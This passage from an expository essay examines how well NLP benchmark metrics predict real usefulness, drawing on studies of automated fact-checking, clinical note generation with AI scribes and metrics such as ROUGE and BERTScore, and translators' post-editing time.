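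Glockner and colleagues call evidence that makes a claim impossible *global counter-evidence*. The shark case instead required a *source guarantee*, the assurance that a piece of evidence is, or refers to, the claimant's own reason for the claim. Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had dealt with 100 misleading claims and set aside 25 that involved, for example, doctored images or scam websites. Of the other 75, the fact-checkers had refuted 20 (27%) with global counter-evidence, while 49 (65%) needed a source guarantee. In five cases the fact-checkers only reported that no trustworthy evidence supported the claim, and in one they relied on expert statements.

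The missing evidence also distorts scores. Researchers usually collect claims after the fact-checkers have finished, so the evidence they gather from the web may include the published verdict or a repetition of it. Glockner and colleagues call this *leaked* evidence. Among ten datasets of real misinformation, they found none whose evidence was both free of leaks and sufficient to settle the claims. Their automatic search of MultiFC, a large collection from 26 fact-checking organisations, found leaks for 69.7% of 16,244 misinformation claims. They then trained a model to predict PolitiFact's verdicts. Its F1 score was about 59 out of 100 on claims with leaked evidence and 26 on the rest. Those two groups contain different claims, but a further test on the same claims with and without the leaks confirmed the effect.

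Old fact-checks are useful because false claims come back in new wording, and a program that recognises them saves somebody from doing the same research twice. Glockner and colleagues agree, and their criticism applies only to new claims. Their evidence also comes from just two English-language organisations and from claims that those organisations thought worth checking. Still, a more powerful model would not remove the difficulty by itself. To find out why somebody believes a claim, a system needs to know who made it and where, and a dataset that contains only the claim's text leaves that out.

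### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren and colleagues' interviews show that fact-checkers need more than a correct label. Fact-checkers are responsible for what they publish, so before using a program's verdict they would have to open each source and confirm that it supports the conclusion. They therefore wanted to know which sources a tool had searched, with what terms, and why it had selected one document over another. One journalist had used a claim-detection tool whose makers explained it in a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. The journalist wanted instead a description of the steps in a reporter's terms, such as which tweets the tool had searched and how it had narrowed them down.

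Many tools express uncertainty as a percentage. A Polish fact-checker said of a 70% figure with no explanation, "I would be more sceptical, not less". The fact-checker would have welcomed a reason for the uncertainty, for example that the key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers.

The labels were also a problem. Half-true claims take more explaining than false ones, and some organisations, including Full Fact, publish a verdict of a sentence or more instead of a label. Benchmark builders often leave these organisations out because their verdicts don't fit a classification task, so the gold standard excludes fact-checkers who have decided that labels oversimplify.

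Warren and colleagues also cite an earlier trial in which professional journalists evaluated a tool that predicts verdicts. The journalists judged that it classified 59% of claims correctly and that 58% of the evidence sentences it retrieved were relevant. With those error rates, a user would have to repeat most of the research.

Even the choice of a claim, which looks like a simpler problem, does not reduce easily to one score. Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2025), in *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, list ten factors that can make a claim worth checking, among them its potential harm, how far it has spread, how urgent it is and whether anyone can verify it. They built a prototype that ranks claims on four such factors and tried it with 16 professionals. For each factor, a model estimates the probability *P* that the claim has the property, and the user sets a weight *W* between 0 and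 1 with a slider. The program ranks claims by

score = *W*₁²*P*₁² + *W*₂²*P*₂² + *W*₃²*P*₃² + *W*₄²*P*₄²

The sliders can change which of two claims a fact-checker sees first. Suppose claim A scores 0.9 for being verifiable and 0.3 for being harmful, and claim B scores 0.6 and 0.8. A fact-checker who sets the weights to 1 and 0.2 will see A first (0.81 against 0.39). A colleague who sets them to 0.5 and 1 will see B first (0.73 against 0.29). Each order suits the person who chose the weights, but a benchmark with a single check-worthiness ranking would count one of them as wrong.

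Asking fact-checkers for their priorities may not establish the right weights either. The participants rated harm as the most important factor, at 4.81 out of 5, and verifiability as the least, at 4.44. But when they picked claims, they gave verifiability an average weight of 0.79 and harm 0.64. With 16 people, neither difference was statistically significant. The study has firmer evidence that participants applied the factors in a hierarchy, which a single score cannot show. CheckThat! has had annotators label several such factors separately, but Liu and colleagues note that little is known about why its organisers chose those factors.

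### Tests with journalists and the public

Ten or sixteen interviews can reveal a missing requirement, but they cannot show whether people do better work with a tool. Three larger studies come closer to answering that.

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) reports both a metric gain and the opinions of journalists. The system it describes breaks a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, searches the web for answers, and predicts one of six verdicts from "pants on fire" to "true". To avoid leaking the verdict, the system ignores fact-checkers' websites and any page newer than the claim. It reached a "soft accuracy" of 0.80, against 0.68 for the best earlier system. Soft accuracy counts a verdict as correct if it is at most one step away from the fact-checker's, so a program that always answered "half true" would score 0.5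 if all six verdicts were equally common.

Altoe and colleagues then showed 103 journalists the system's output for five claims. In 81% of the ratings, the journalists judged its summaries at least as credible and rigorous as those by human fact-checkers. But their comments repeatedly raised the question of how the system selects its sources, as the fact-checkers had in the interviews. None of the journalists used the system to check a claim, so this was still intrinsic evaluation, with journalists instead of a program doing the scoring. The system took 15 to 16 minutes per claim on a laptop, and the study did not compare this with how long a journalist would take.

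In *Beyond Transparency*, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) asked 406 crowdworkers and journalists to judge news items with the help of an AI system's truthfulness rating. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw the rating with a written explanation. Both kinds of explanation made the system seem more useful and easier to understand.

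The effect on accuracy was less clear. Median accuracy was highest with written explanations, but results also varied more from person to person. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance", though they also write that explanations contributed to higher performance. The safest reading is that explanations reliably raised perceived usefulness but not accuracy. Human experts had written the written explanations to imitate an ideal system, so they were better than most software could be expected to provide. If even these had an uncertain effect, a better score for generated explanations would be weak evidence that users will judge more accurately.

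Althea offers the most direct comparison between a benchmark and its users, because Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested the same system on both. On AVeriTeC claims it had the best *macro-F1* of four systems. This metric is the plain average of the F1 scores for each verdict:

(0.68 for supported + 0.80 for refuted + 0.23 for unclear or conflicting) / 3 = 0.57

The runner-up scored 0.53. Althea did worst on the mixed claims, the kind that fact-checkers also find hardest, although its rivals did worse still.

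In the experiment, 961 American adults judged claims under one of four conditions. Two groups used Althea, which gave one group a finished verdict with its evidence and guided the other through the evidence first. A third group searched on their own with any tools they liked, and the control group read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged new claims without Althea.

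| Condition | Correct just after the task | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea, finished verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Althea, guided | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Here a system with a leading score did help its users while they had it. The gain was about 25 percentage points compared with reading unrelated news, but about 11 points compared with searching the web, which anyone checking a claim can do. The gain did not carry over to new claims once the tool was gone, which matters more to a teacher than to someone who can keep using it. The people who searched for themselves did much better on those new claims, but Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups.

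The experiment cannot show how much Althea's lead on the benchmark helped users, because no participant used the runner-up. A system with a macro-F1 of 0.53 might have helped just as much. The claims also favoured Althea, which looks up published fact-checks, because professional fact-checkers had already settled nearly all of them. The finished-verdict version displayed the professionals' own classification. Althea would have had no fact-check to look up for a claim like the one about sharks on the day it first appeared. The participants were also members of the public, whose task ended with a judgment, whereas a journalist would still have had to write an article.

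### Narrow tasks inside working tools

A shared task doesn't have to cover the whole job of fact-checking. Researchers need to isolate a part of the job to improve it, and Warren and colleagues found that the tools available to fact-checkers already tend to do one job each. Despite their criticism, Glockner and colleagues recommend smaller tasks, each built around one strategy that human fact-checkers use.

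Claim detection is the best-documented success. Six of the ten fact-checkers in the interviews used AI tools to monitor social media or debates, including one by Full Fact that flags checkable statements in live debates. They were generally positive about these tools, which saved them monitoring work and caught claims they might have missed. Most felt little need to know how the tools worked. Users can tolerate an error rate in claim detection that they would reject in a tool that gives verdicts, because they can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, while a bad verdict could damage the organisation's credibility. Price and language were bigger obstacles. A Nigerian journalist could no longer afford the premium features of some debate tools and found that speech tools misheard African accents.

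The 16 professionals in the study by Liu and colleagues relied heavily on such software. Eleven used tools made for fact-checking, by Meta, Full Fact, the non-profit Meedan or others, and the rest used general monitoring software. Ten said that at least 60% of the claims they checked came from these tools. That figure is probably high for the profession, because Liu and colleagues recruited from organisations with technology partners. It also includes claims found with simple monitoring programs, which owe little to NLP benchmarks. Despite this reliance, users of Meta's tool had complained that they could not tell how its ranking combined popularity with reports from the public.

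*Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers from 28 organisations, some of which have built their own systems or public chatbots on large language models. The fact-checkers treated the models as assistants in a process that people direct, and still complained of invented facts, untraceable sources and uneven quality across languages. *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (2026), by the same researchers, found that fact-checkers also think AI Note Writers, programs that draft notes for community-based fact-checking, can support professional work but not replace it. *Mapeando los usos y percepciones de la IA en las organizaciones*, a survey of fact-checking organisations in Mediterranean Europe, found that they value AI for the repetitive jobs of transcription, translation and monitoring.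 Only seven (36.8%) had developed their own tools.

One of the CheckThat! tasks for 2026 is a narrow problem chosen with the user's next step in mind. A social media post may say, without a link, that a "Stanford study" proves vaccines don't work. The system has to find the paper in a fixed collection. It scores 1 if it ranks the right paper first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and 0 if the paper is ranked any lower. Struß and colleagues justify the task with the argument about missing counter-evidence, since a fact-checker who has the paper can judge its quality and see whether the post misreports it. The output is useful even if no other step is automatic. The task is still easier than the real search, because every test post refers to a paper in the collection, while a fact-checker also has to deal with studies that never existed.

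## When the metric weighs errors differently from the user: clinical notes

Shared tasks on clinical notes, unlike many in fact-checking, set systems nearly the same job as the user's. After a consultation, a doctor has to write up the patient's history, the examination, any test results and the plan, and the tasks ask systems to produce the same note from a transcript. The main problem is the metric. Doctors mind some errors far more than others, because one wrong word can change a patient's treatment. Nair, Schumacher and Kannan (2023), in *Generating medically-accurate summaries of patient-provider dialogue*, give the example of a summary that records no fever when the patient has one. The usual metrics treat that as a difference of a word or two in a long text.

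### How MEDIQA-Chat 2023 scored the notes

MEDIQA-Chat 2023 was a shared task on turning conversations between doctors and patients into notes. Its organisers hoped that doctors would one day edit and approve generated notes instead of writing them (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023, *Overview of the MEDIQA-Chat 2023 Shared Tasks*). Seventeen teams took part, nine of them in the task of producing a complete note. For that task, the organisers supplied 67 conversations with notes for training, 20 for development and 40 for the test.

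They scored the complete notes in two ways. The first compared the whole note with the gold standard using ROUGE-1. The second split the note into up to four sections and, for each section, averaged the scores from ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT (a model trained to predict human ratings). They used only ROUGE-1 for whole notes because the other two metrics cannot handle more than 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

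ROUGE, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), counts the units that a generated text shares with a human-written one. In ROUGE-1 the units are single words, in any order:

precision = matching words / words in the generated note

recall = matching words / words in the gold-standard note

The F1 formula given earlier for place names combines the two.

BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, also gives credit for words with similar meanings. It takes four steps:

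1. A language model turns every word of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context.
2. For each word in the gold standard, the program finds the generated word with the most similar vector and records the similarity, which is at most 1.
3. The average of these similarities is the recall. Precision is the same calculation starting from the generated words.
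4. The F1 formula combines the two.

Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore for cases that word matching gets wrong. If the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", two older metrics, BLEU and METEOR, give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars".

The two ways of scoring complete notes sometimes gave very different rankings. Of 23 submissions, one by the team Teddysum came 4th on whole notes and 18th by section, while SummQA's came 15th and 4th. The scores may also have depended on style. Ben Abacha and colleagues ran GPT-4 with a short instruction and got a ROUGE-1 score of 0.518 on whole notes. The winning team, WangLab, also used GPT-4 but showed it similar notes from the training data, and scored 0.614. The examples may have improved the content, but they also showed the model the wording of the gold-standard notes, and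 ROUGE-1 rises with either better content or closer wording.

### A missing "no"

Suppose a doctor's note reads "Sore throat for three days with fever. No allergy to penicillin." One system rewords the note without changing its meaning, while another reproduces it but drops the "No".

| Generated note | Matching words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days of sore throat and fever. Not allergic to penicillin. | 7 | 7/11 | 7/11 | 0.64 |
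| Sore throat for three days with fever. Allergy to penicillin. | 10 | 10/10 | 10/11 | 0.95 |

The dangerous note scores much higher. A doctor who relied on it might avoid penicillin and prescribe a less suitable antibiotic. Adding a "no" when the patient is allergic is an even worse error, but the score is again 0.95, because F1 stays the same when the two texts swap places.

BERTScore should narrow the gap, since "allergic" is close in meaning to "allergy". But in the dangerous note every word except one still has a near-perfect match. An optional setting could even make matters worse, because it weights words by their rarity:

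weight = −log(share of gold-standard texts that contain the word)

If "no" occurs in 90% of notes and "penicillin" in 5%, their weights are 0.11 and 3.0, so leaving out "no" barely changes the score.

Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026), in *Objectify, Don't Delete*, measured the effect on the competition's data. They work for Suki AI, which sells software for writing clinical notes. They took the 40 gold-standard notes from the MEDIQA-Chat test, introduced one defect at a time, and compared each damaged note with the original. An undamaged note would score a perfect 1.

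| Planted defect | Fall in ROUGE-1 | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Wordy version of the patient's main complaint | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Invented normal finding in the physical examination | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Detail deleted | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Patient's sex contradicts the chart | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Sentence from the plan moved into the history | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Wordiness lowered the score about twice as much as an invented examination finding did. Moving a sentence to the wrong section left ROUGE-1 unchanged, because the metric ignores word order. Yet misplaced content was among the most common complaints from clinicians using the company's product, raised by 10% of the users who left unfavourable comments. The drops in score are also small compared with the differences between competing systems. WangLab's best two submissions were 0.029 apart on whole notes, and a system that invented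 an examination finding in every note would lose only about half that much.

The reference notes also contain errors. One describes tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who came in with pain in the right arm, so a system that wrote "right wrist" would lose a matching word. When clinicians checked all 40 notes against the transcripts, they confirmed at least one unsupported sentence in 32 and at least one missing fact in every note. The clinician who settled the disputed cases knew what the company's software had flagged, which may have raised the counts. But Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, also found significant discrepancies in all 45 notes they audited from the collection behind the competition, averaging seven per note.

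### Five doctors, 57 consultations and 18 metrics

*Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic scores, including ROUGE and BERTScore, with the work of correcting a note. The study used ten versions of BART, a language model far weaker than today's, so its error counts are out of date, but both metrics are still in use.

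The study used 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each, acted out from case cards and transcribed by speech recognition software. For every consultation, five practising GPs each listened to the recording, took notes and then corrected five versions of the patient's history. Four came from the models and one from the doctor in the consultation, but the GPs did not know that a human had written any of them. Software timed the corrections. The GPs also listed every incorrect statement and every omission, and marked an error as critical if it could lead to legal liability. Each GP spent about 30 hours on this, and together they corrected 1,425 notes.

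| Average per note | Doctor's note | Generated note |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read and correct | 96.5 seconds | 136.4 seconds |
| Incorrect statements | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Omissions | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Length in sentences | 16.9 | 21.5 |

The GPs did not agree closely about the errors in the notes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the lowest value normally acceptable, they scored 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Some doctors record everything, while others write down only the most important facts. A senior clinician reviewed two of the doctors' own notes and found real mistakes in one, such as a statement that the entire family had been vomiting when only one child had been ill. In the other, the supposed errors were reasonable inferences by the consulting doctor.

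Moramarco and colleagues then tested how well 18 automatic metrics agreed with these judgments. One was *Levenshtein distance*, the same edit distance as in the glossing example but counted in characters. The table gives the rank correlation for some of the metrics. A correlation of 1 means that the metric and the GPs ranked the notes in the same order.

| Metric | Correction time, compared with the doctor's note | Correction time, compared with the corrected note | Number of errors |
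|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| METEOR (words, stems and synonyms) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-2 (pairs of words) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| BLEU (sequences of words) | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Shared medical concepts | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Word error rate | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The first column comes closest to a shared task, where the gold standard is a note that a doctor wrote independently. The second column makes the metrics look better than they are, because the GPs made the corrected note by editing the generated one. The third column uses each metric's best result against any of three reference notes.

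The number of sentences in a generated note had a correlation of 0.41 with correction time. Only the top three metrics in the first column did better, and METEOR did so only slightly. ROUGE-1, which was used to rank complete notes in MEDIQA-Chat a year later, predicted a doctor's editing time less well than the number of sentences did. Levenshtein distance doesn't account for meaning, but it had the strongest correlation with correction time in both columns, probably because it measures something close to editing work.

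However, a note that needs little editing can still be dangerous. Changing "Allergy to penicillin" to "No allergy to penicillin" takes four keystrokes, so a note with this error also does well on edit distance. The GPs' instructions classed a wrong number of bowel movements a day as a critical error and the wrong kind of takeaway restaurant as a minor one, yet both take a moment to fix. Moramarco and colleagues did not report how well the metrics agreed with the critical errors alone. Their results support edit distance as a rough measure of the work needed to correct a note once a doctor has noticed the errors.

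### Can a metric give errors the right weights?

The penicillin example counts against word overlap, not against automatic scoring in general. Organisers could instead add up a note's errors, each multiplied by its importance:

penalty = sum over error types of (weight × number of errors)

If a wrong allergy has a weight of 10 and a harmless rewording has a weight of 0, the two example notes get penalties of 10 and 0, and the safe one ranks higher. The organisers would need sensible weights and a reliable way to find the errors.

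Early attempts had mixed results. *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of BERTScore that gives medical terms double weight. Averaged over several datasets, it agreed with human annotators slightly less well than the comparable ordinary version (0.26 against 0.28 on a combined measure). Double weighting would not help with the penicillin note either. If "sore", "throat", "fever", "allergy" and "penicillin" count double in ROUGE-1, the dangerous version's score rises from 0.95 to 0.97, because "no" is an ordinary word and gets no extra weight. The researchers also trained a metric, ClinicalBLEURT, on texts that experts had graded by weighted errors. Of 21 metrics, it was the best at detecting invented content in three of the four sections of the in-house notes, but it had the lowest combined score,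 at 0.12, while the recall version of ROUGE-1 had 0.48.

Newer metrics use a large language model as a judge. The judge reads the transcript as well as the note, so it doesn't depend on a gold-standard note with errors of its own. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of this research, finds such judges informative when the criteria fit the kind of document. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote separate criteria for each of 823 cases, and a model checked each criterion. With such criteria, omitting an allergy can count more for a patient who needs antibiotics than for one with a sprained ankle.

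Evidence is inconsistent on how well AI judges match clinicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study with high agreement on clinical summaries, another in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges, and a third in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends testing a judge separately on every criterion.

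Results from Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the company Composo AI, help to explain why. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error: 298 lacked a fact from the consultation, and 202 had something added or altered. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the other, which guessing would achieve half the time. Across eight designs, the judges succeeded in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. Omissions are harder to detect because the note contains no sentence for the judge to check against the transcript.

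A judge of this kind has a good chance of catching "allergy to penicillin" when the patient has no such allergy, but it would often miss the omission of a real one. This gap is serious because omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in AI-written notes in three published audits. Fox and colleagues also ran 142 consultations through three commercial products and found a verified failure in 31% of the resulting notes. The largest group of failures was missing or incorrect allergy or medication information.

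The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. But the more sensitive of two such methods caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it falsely flagged 6% of the notes without errors. In an earlier experiment with planted errors, doctors noticed omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness seems specific to the models.

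Setting the weights may be the easier half of the problem. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the severity of the same details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect). With a written grading guide, two models reached 0.66, although these were different models grading different details. An independent clinician who used the guide on 12 findings gave the same grade for nine and was one grade away on the other three. The sample is small, but it suggests that clinicians can agree on weights if somebody writes down what the grades mean.

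Gupta and colleagues also built judges that each detect one kind of error. These found a median of 95% of the planted defects, which had barely changed ROUGE and BERTScore. They did much worse on defects that clinicians had marked in real notes, where the judges for misplaced content found only 13%. The company then compared the judges' error rates with the ratings clinicians had given 1,446 notes in ordinary use. Better-rated notes had fewer errors on average, but the correlation was weak, at −0.15. Notes with the top rating still left out about 21% of the facts discussed.

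This last result is hard to interpret. Some of the missing facts may not have mattered, and busy clinicians may have overlooked others. If they overlooked important ones, their satisfaction is also a poor guide to safety, and a metric that predicted their ratings perfectly would still miss dangerous errors.

Error weighting can fix part of the problem. It already works fairly well for content that a system has invented or changed, including the missing "no". For omissions, shared-task organisers would still need clinicians to check at least a sample of the notes.

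### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Doctors now use commercial versions of these systems, called *ambient scribes*, to record consultations and draft notes. Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested whether they help.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which researchers assigned 238 physicians from 14 specialties to one of three groups. For two months, one group could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another could use a scribe called Nabla, and the third worked as usual. The researchers measured time spent on notes with computer logs and burnout with questionnaires. The second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, tested a scribe called Abridge with 66 practitioners over 24 weeks. According to *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the health system could not introduce the scribe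 to everyone at once, so the practitioners received it in stages. The results appear in the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*.

| | DAX Copilot (UCLA) | Nabla (UCLA) | Abridge (Wisconsin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on notes | 1.7% less than the control group (not significant) | 9.5% less than the control group | 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, less a day |
| Exhaustion | 0.32 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4 | 0.23 points lower (borderline) | 0.44 points lower, combined with disengagement |
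| Errors or quality | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.7 out of 5) | Significant inaccuracies "occasionally" (2.8 out of 5) | No loss of note quality |

The quality result for Abridge comes from Consultant360's summary, *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. The market research firm EMARKETER reports in *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* that, compared with the control group in the UCLA trial, Nabla saved 23 seconds per note and DAX saved 5. These averages may understate the time a scribe saves when it is used, because the physicians used DAX in only 34% of visits and Nabla in 30%.

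Both UCLA groups also scored better than the control group on a general burnout questionnaire, by 2.8 points for DAX and 2.7 for Nabla on a scale from 10 to 50. Lukac and colleagues treat the burnout results as provisional because they were secondary outcomes and physicians who know they have a new tool may answer more favorably. Physicians also estimated the inaccuracies themselves, so any errors they didn't notice are missing from the estimates. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

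A third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two scribes in turn, also found less burnout and less time on notes, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*. But *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the available studies, randomised or not, and its estimate of the effect on documentation time was too uncertain to rule out a substantial increase.

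Results from studies without a control group tend to look more impressive. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe, but nobody knows what would have happened without the scribe. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most users thought they were saving hours a week outside clinic time, while the logs recorded 13.6 fewer minutes a day spent writing notes. That study found no significant change in burnout.

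### What a similarity score could have forecast

Before the UCLA trial, a hospital could have run DAX and Nabla on recorded consultations and compared the notes with those its doctors wrote. A very low score would have been a useful warning. In the 2022 study, notes further from the doctor's version tended to take longer to correct, and edit distance would have been a better choice than ROUGE-1. But those correlations come from individual notes by a mix of weak and strong models, so they are little help in comparing two commercial products of similar quality.

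The hospital also could not have learned from the score how serious the remaining errors were. A severity-weighted count might have shown this, at least for invented and altered content. The physicians saw little difference between the two scribes in how serious their errors were.

Physicians' time and exhaustion are harder to forecast from the notes. The physicians with DAX spent almost as long on their notes as the control group but reported less exhaustion, so even a perfect forecast of the time saved would have missed that benefit. Perhaps they found editing a draft less tiring than writing from memory, or paid more attention to the patient because they no longer had to type. Comparing finished texts cannot detect either effect or show that physicians would leave the scribes off in about two-thirds of visits.

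The result also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. In a small, non-randomised emergency department pilot, described in the same review as the Wisconsin trial, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients when they used an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes when they had a human one. The adult notes were of similar quality, but physicians in a department that already employed human scribes would have spent more time in notes after switching to AI.

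## When checking and correcting output cancels the gain: translation

A translator who corrects machine output, like a doctor who edits an AI scribe's draft, has to read the text before knowing whether it has saved any work. Translators call this kind of correction *post-editing*. Researchers have timed it with better and worse systems, so translation is a good way to test whether a higher score leaves the user with less to do.

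### The break-even point

The librarian's sum applies to translation too. Translation software divides a text into *segments*, usually sentences. If *V* is the time to read and check a machine-translated segment, *e* the share of segments that need repair and *C* the time to repair one, post-editing takes on average

*V* + *eC*

per segment, which has to be less than *S*, the time to translate one from scratch. The break-even point is therefore

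*e* = (*S* − *V*) / *C*

Suppose *S* is 60 seconds, *V* is 15 and *C* is 70. The break-even *e* is 45/70, or about 0.64, so the translator could repair almost two segments in three and still save time. With the librarian's figures (6, 5 and 12 seconds), the limit is one sentence in twelve. The translator's limit is higher because reading a translation takes much less time than writing one, whereas checking a marked sentence took the librarian nearly as long as marking it. The linguists who preferred to gloss from scratch were probably in a position closer to the librarian's.

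Now suppose a new system reduces the share of faulty segments from 30% to 20%:

| System | *e* | *V* | Average time per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.30 | 15 s | 15 + 21 = 36 s |
| New, errors as easy to spot as before | 0.20 | 15 s | 15 + 14 = 29 s |
| New, remaining errors harder to spot | 0.20 | 22 s | 22 + 14 = 36 s |

As in the library, slower checking can cancel the whole gain, because the translator checks every segment but repairs only some. This happens once the increase in *V* reaches *C* times the reduction in *e*.

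In this example, a repair takes longer than a fresh translation because the translator has to find the error and fit the correction around the words being kept. A translator who saw at once that a segment was not worth repairing could delete it and start again. *C* would then be 60 seconds, and the break-even point would rise to 0.75.

### Two experiments on system quality and speed

The clearest evidence that better systems make translators faster comes from Sanchez-Torron and Koehn's *Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editor Productivity* (2016). They built nine English–Spanish phrase-based systems, the standard type before neural networks. They trained the best on 14.7 million sentences and each of the others on half as much data as the one before. The systems' BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, ranged from 24.9 to 30.4.

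Nine professional translators each corrected four news texts of about 650 words. Every translator worked on output from all nine systems, in roughly equal amounts, so a slow translator could not make one system look bad. They averaged 4.06 seconds per word with the best system and 5.03 with the worst. Each extra BLEU point saved about 0.16 seconds per word, or 3% to 4%, and BLEU accounted for 83% of the variation among the nine systems' average times.

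The worst system also led to worse finished texts. After correction, about one in four of its sentences still fell below the acceptance threshold, compared with one in nine for the best system. However, only the difference between the worst system and the one ranked sixth was statistically significant.

So a higher metric score did save translators time here, but a small gain saved very little. The top two teams in a shared task might differ by one BLEU point, which at this rate saves 4 seconds on a 25-word sentence. The difference between translators was much larger, as the fastest took 2.86 seconds per word and the slowest 6.36. The experiment had no group that translated from scratch, so it can't show whether any of the nine systems was worth using.

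In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) filled that gap and tested stronger, neural systems. They translated 99 English segments from news, a lease, an audit report and technical documentation into Czech with 13 systems. Two were commercial products from Google and Microsoft, and ten were the same model saved at different points in its training. Fifteen professionals post-edited the results, and 17 others reviewed the edited texts. For comparison, the researchers mixed in some untranslated text and an existing human translation, which the editors could not tell from machine output.

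The table shows a selection of the results. Similarity compares the text before and after post-editing, where 1 means that the editors changed nothing.

| Starting text | BLEU | Similarity | Post-editing, seconds per word | Review, seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | – | 0.90 | 3.17 | 2.32 |
| M08 | 36.4 | 0.77 | 4.10 | 2.12 |
| Google | 37.6 | 0.80 | 4.52 | 3.12 |
| M01 | 25.4 | 0.65 | 5.13 | 2.29 |
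| None (from scratch) | – | – | 6.00 | 3.37 |
| M10 | 37.4 | 0.77 | 6.45 | 4.83 |
| M11 | 37.4 | 0.80 | 8.01 | 2.34 |
| M06 | 35.7 | 0.77 | 8.25 | 2.53 |

Six of the 13 systems took longer than translating from scratch, one of them only slightly. M01 had by far the lowest BLEU score, but its total time for post-editing and review was shorter than that of any other system except M08. Each extra BLEU point was associated with 0.044 more seconds per word across all 13 systems, but 0.514 fewer across the best eight. Zouhar and colleagues warn against treating the second figure as proof of a benefit, and interpret the two together as a sign of how uncertain the relationship is.

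Higher scores went with fewer changes to the text, but fewer changes did not reliably mean less time. Editors changed M11's output as little as any other system's, yet spent 8 seconds per word on it. One possible reason is that *V* went up. Neural translations read smoothly even where they are wrong, and Zouhar and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this makes post-editing more demanding and error-prone. Their own timings are inconclusive, with no clear trend in the pause before an editor's first change (0.97 seconds per word for M01, 0.55 for M08 and 2.31 for M10).

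Another explanation is that the differences came largely from the editors. M08 and M10 are versions of one model from late in the same training run. Their BLEU scores are a point apart and editors changed their output to the same extent, but editing M10's took 57% longer. That gap is about 15 times the effect that Sanchez-Torron and Koehn found for one BLEU point, and two almost identical systems are unlikely to cause it. Each system's eight documents went to eight different people, so a system that happened to get several slow editors would look slow.

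The Czech experiment is therefore weak evidence that quality doesn't affect speed, and better evidence that differences between people obscure a gain of a point or two. Zouhar and colleagues advise companies not to expect small improvements in automatic scores to reduce post-editing time or improve the finished text by much.

### Newer systems and ordinary agency work

Both experiments used systems that are now outdated, but newer studies answer parts of the same question. In *Extending CREAMT* (2025), professional literary translators were significantly faster when post-editing the output of large language models than when translating from scratch, and the results were about as creative. Literary translation is hard for machines, so this is good evidence that current models can save time even after translators check and correct the output. It doesn't show that a higher-scoring model would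 have saved more time than a lower-scoring one.

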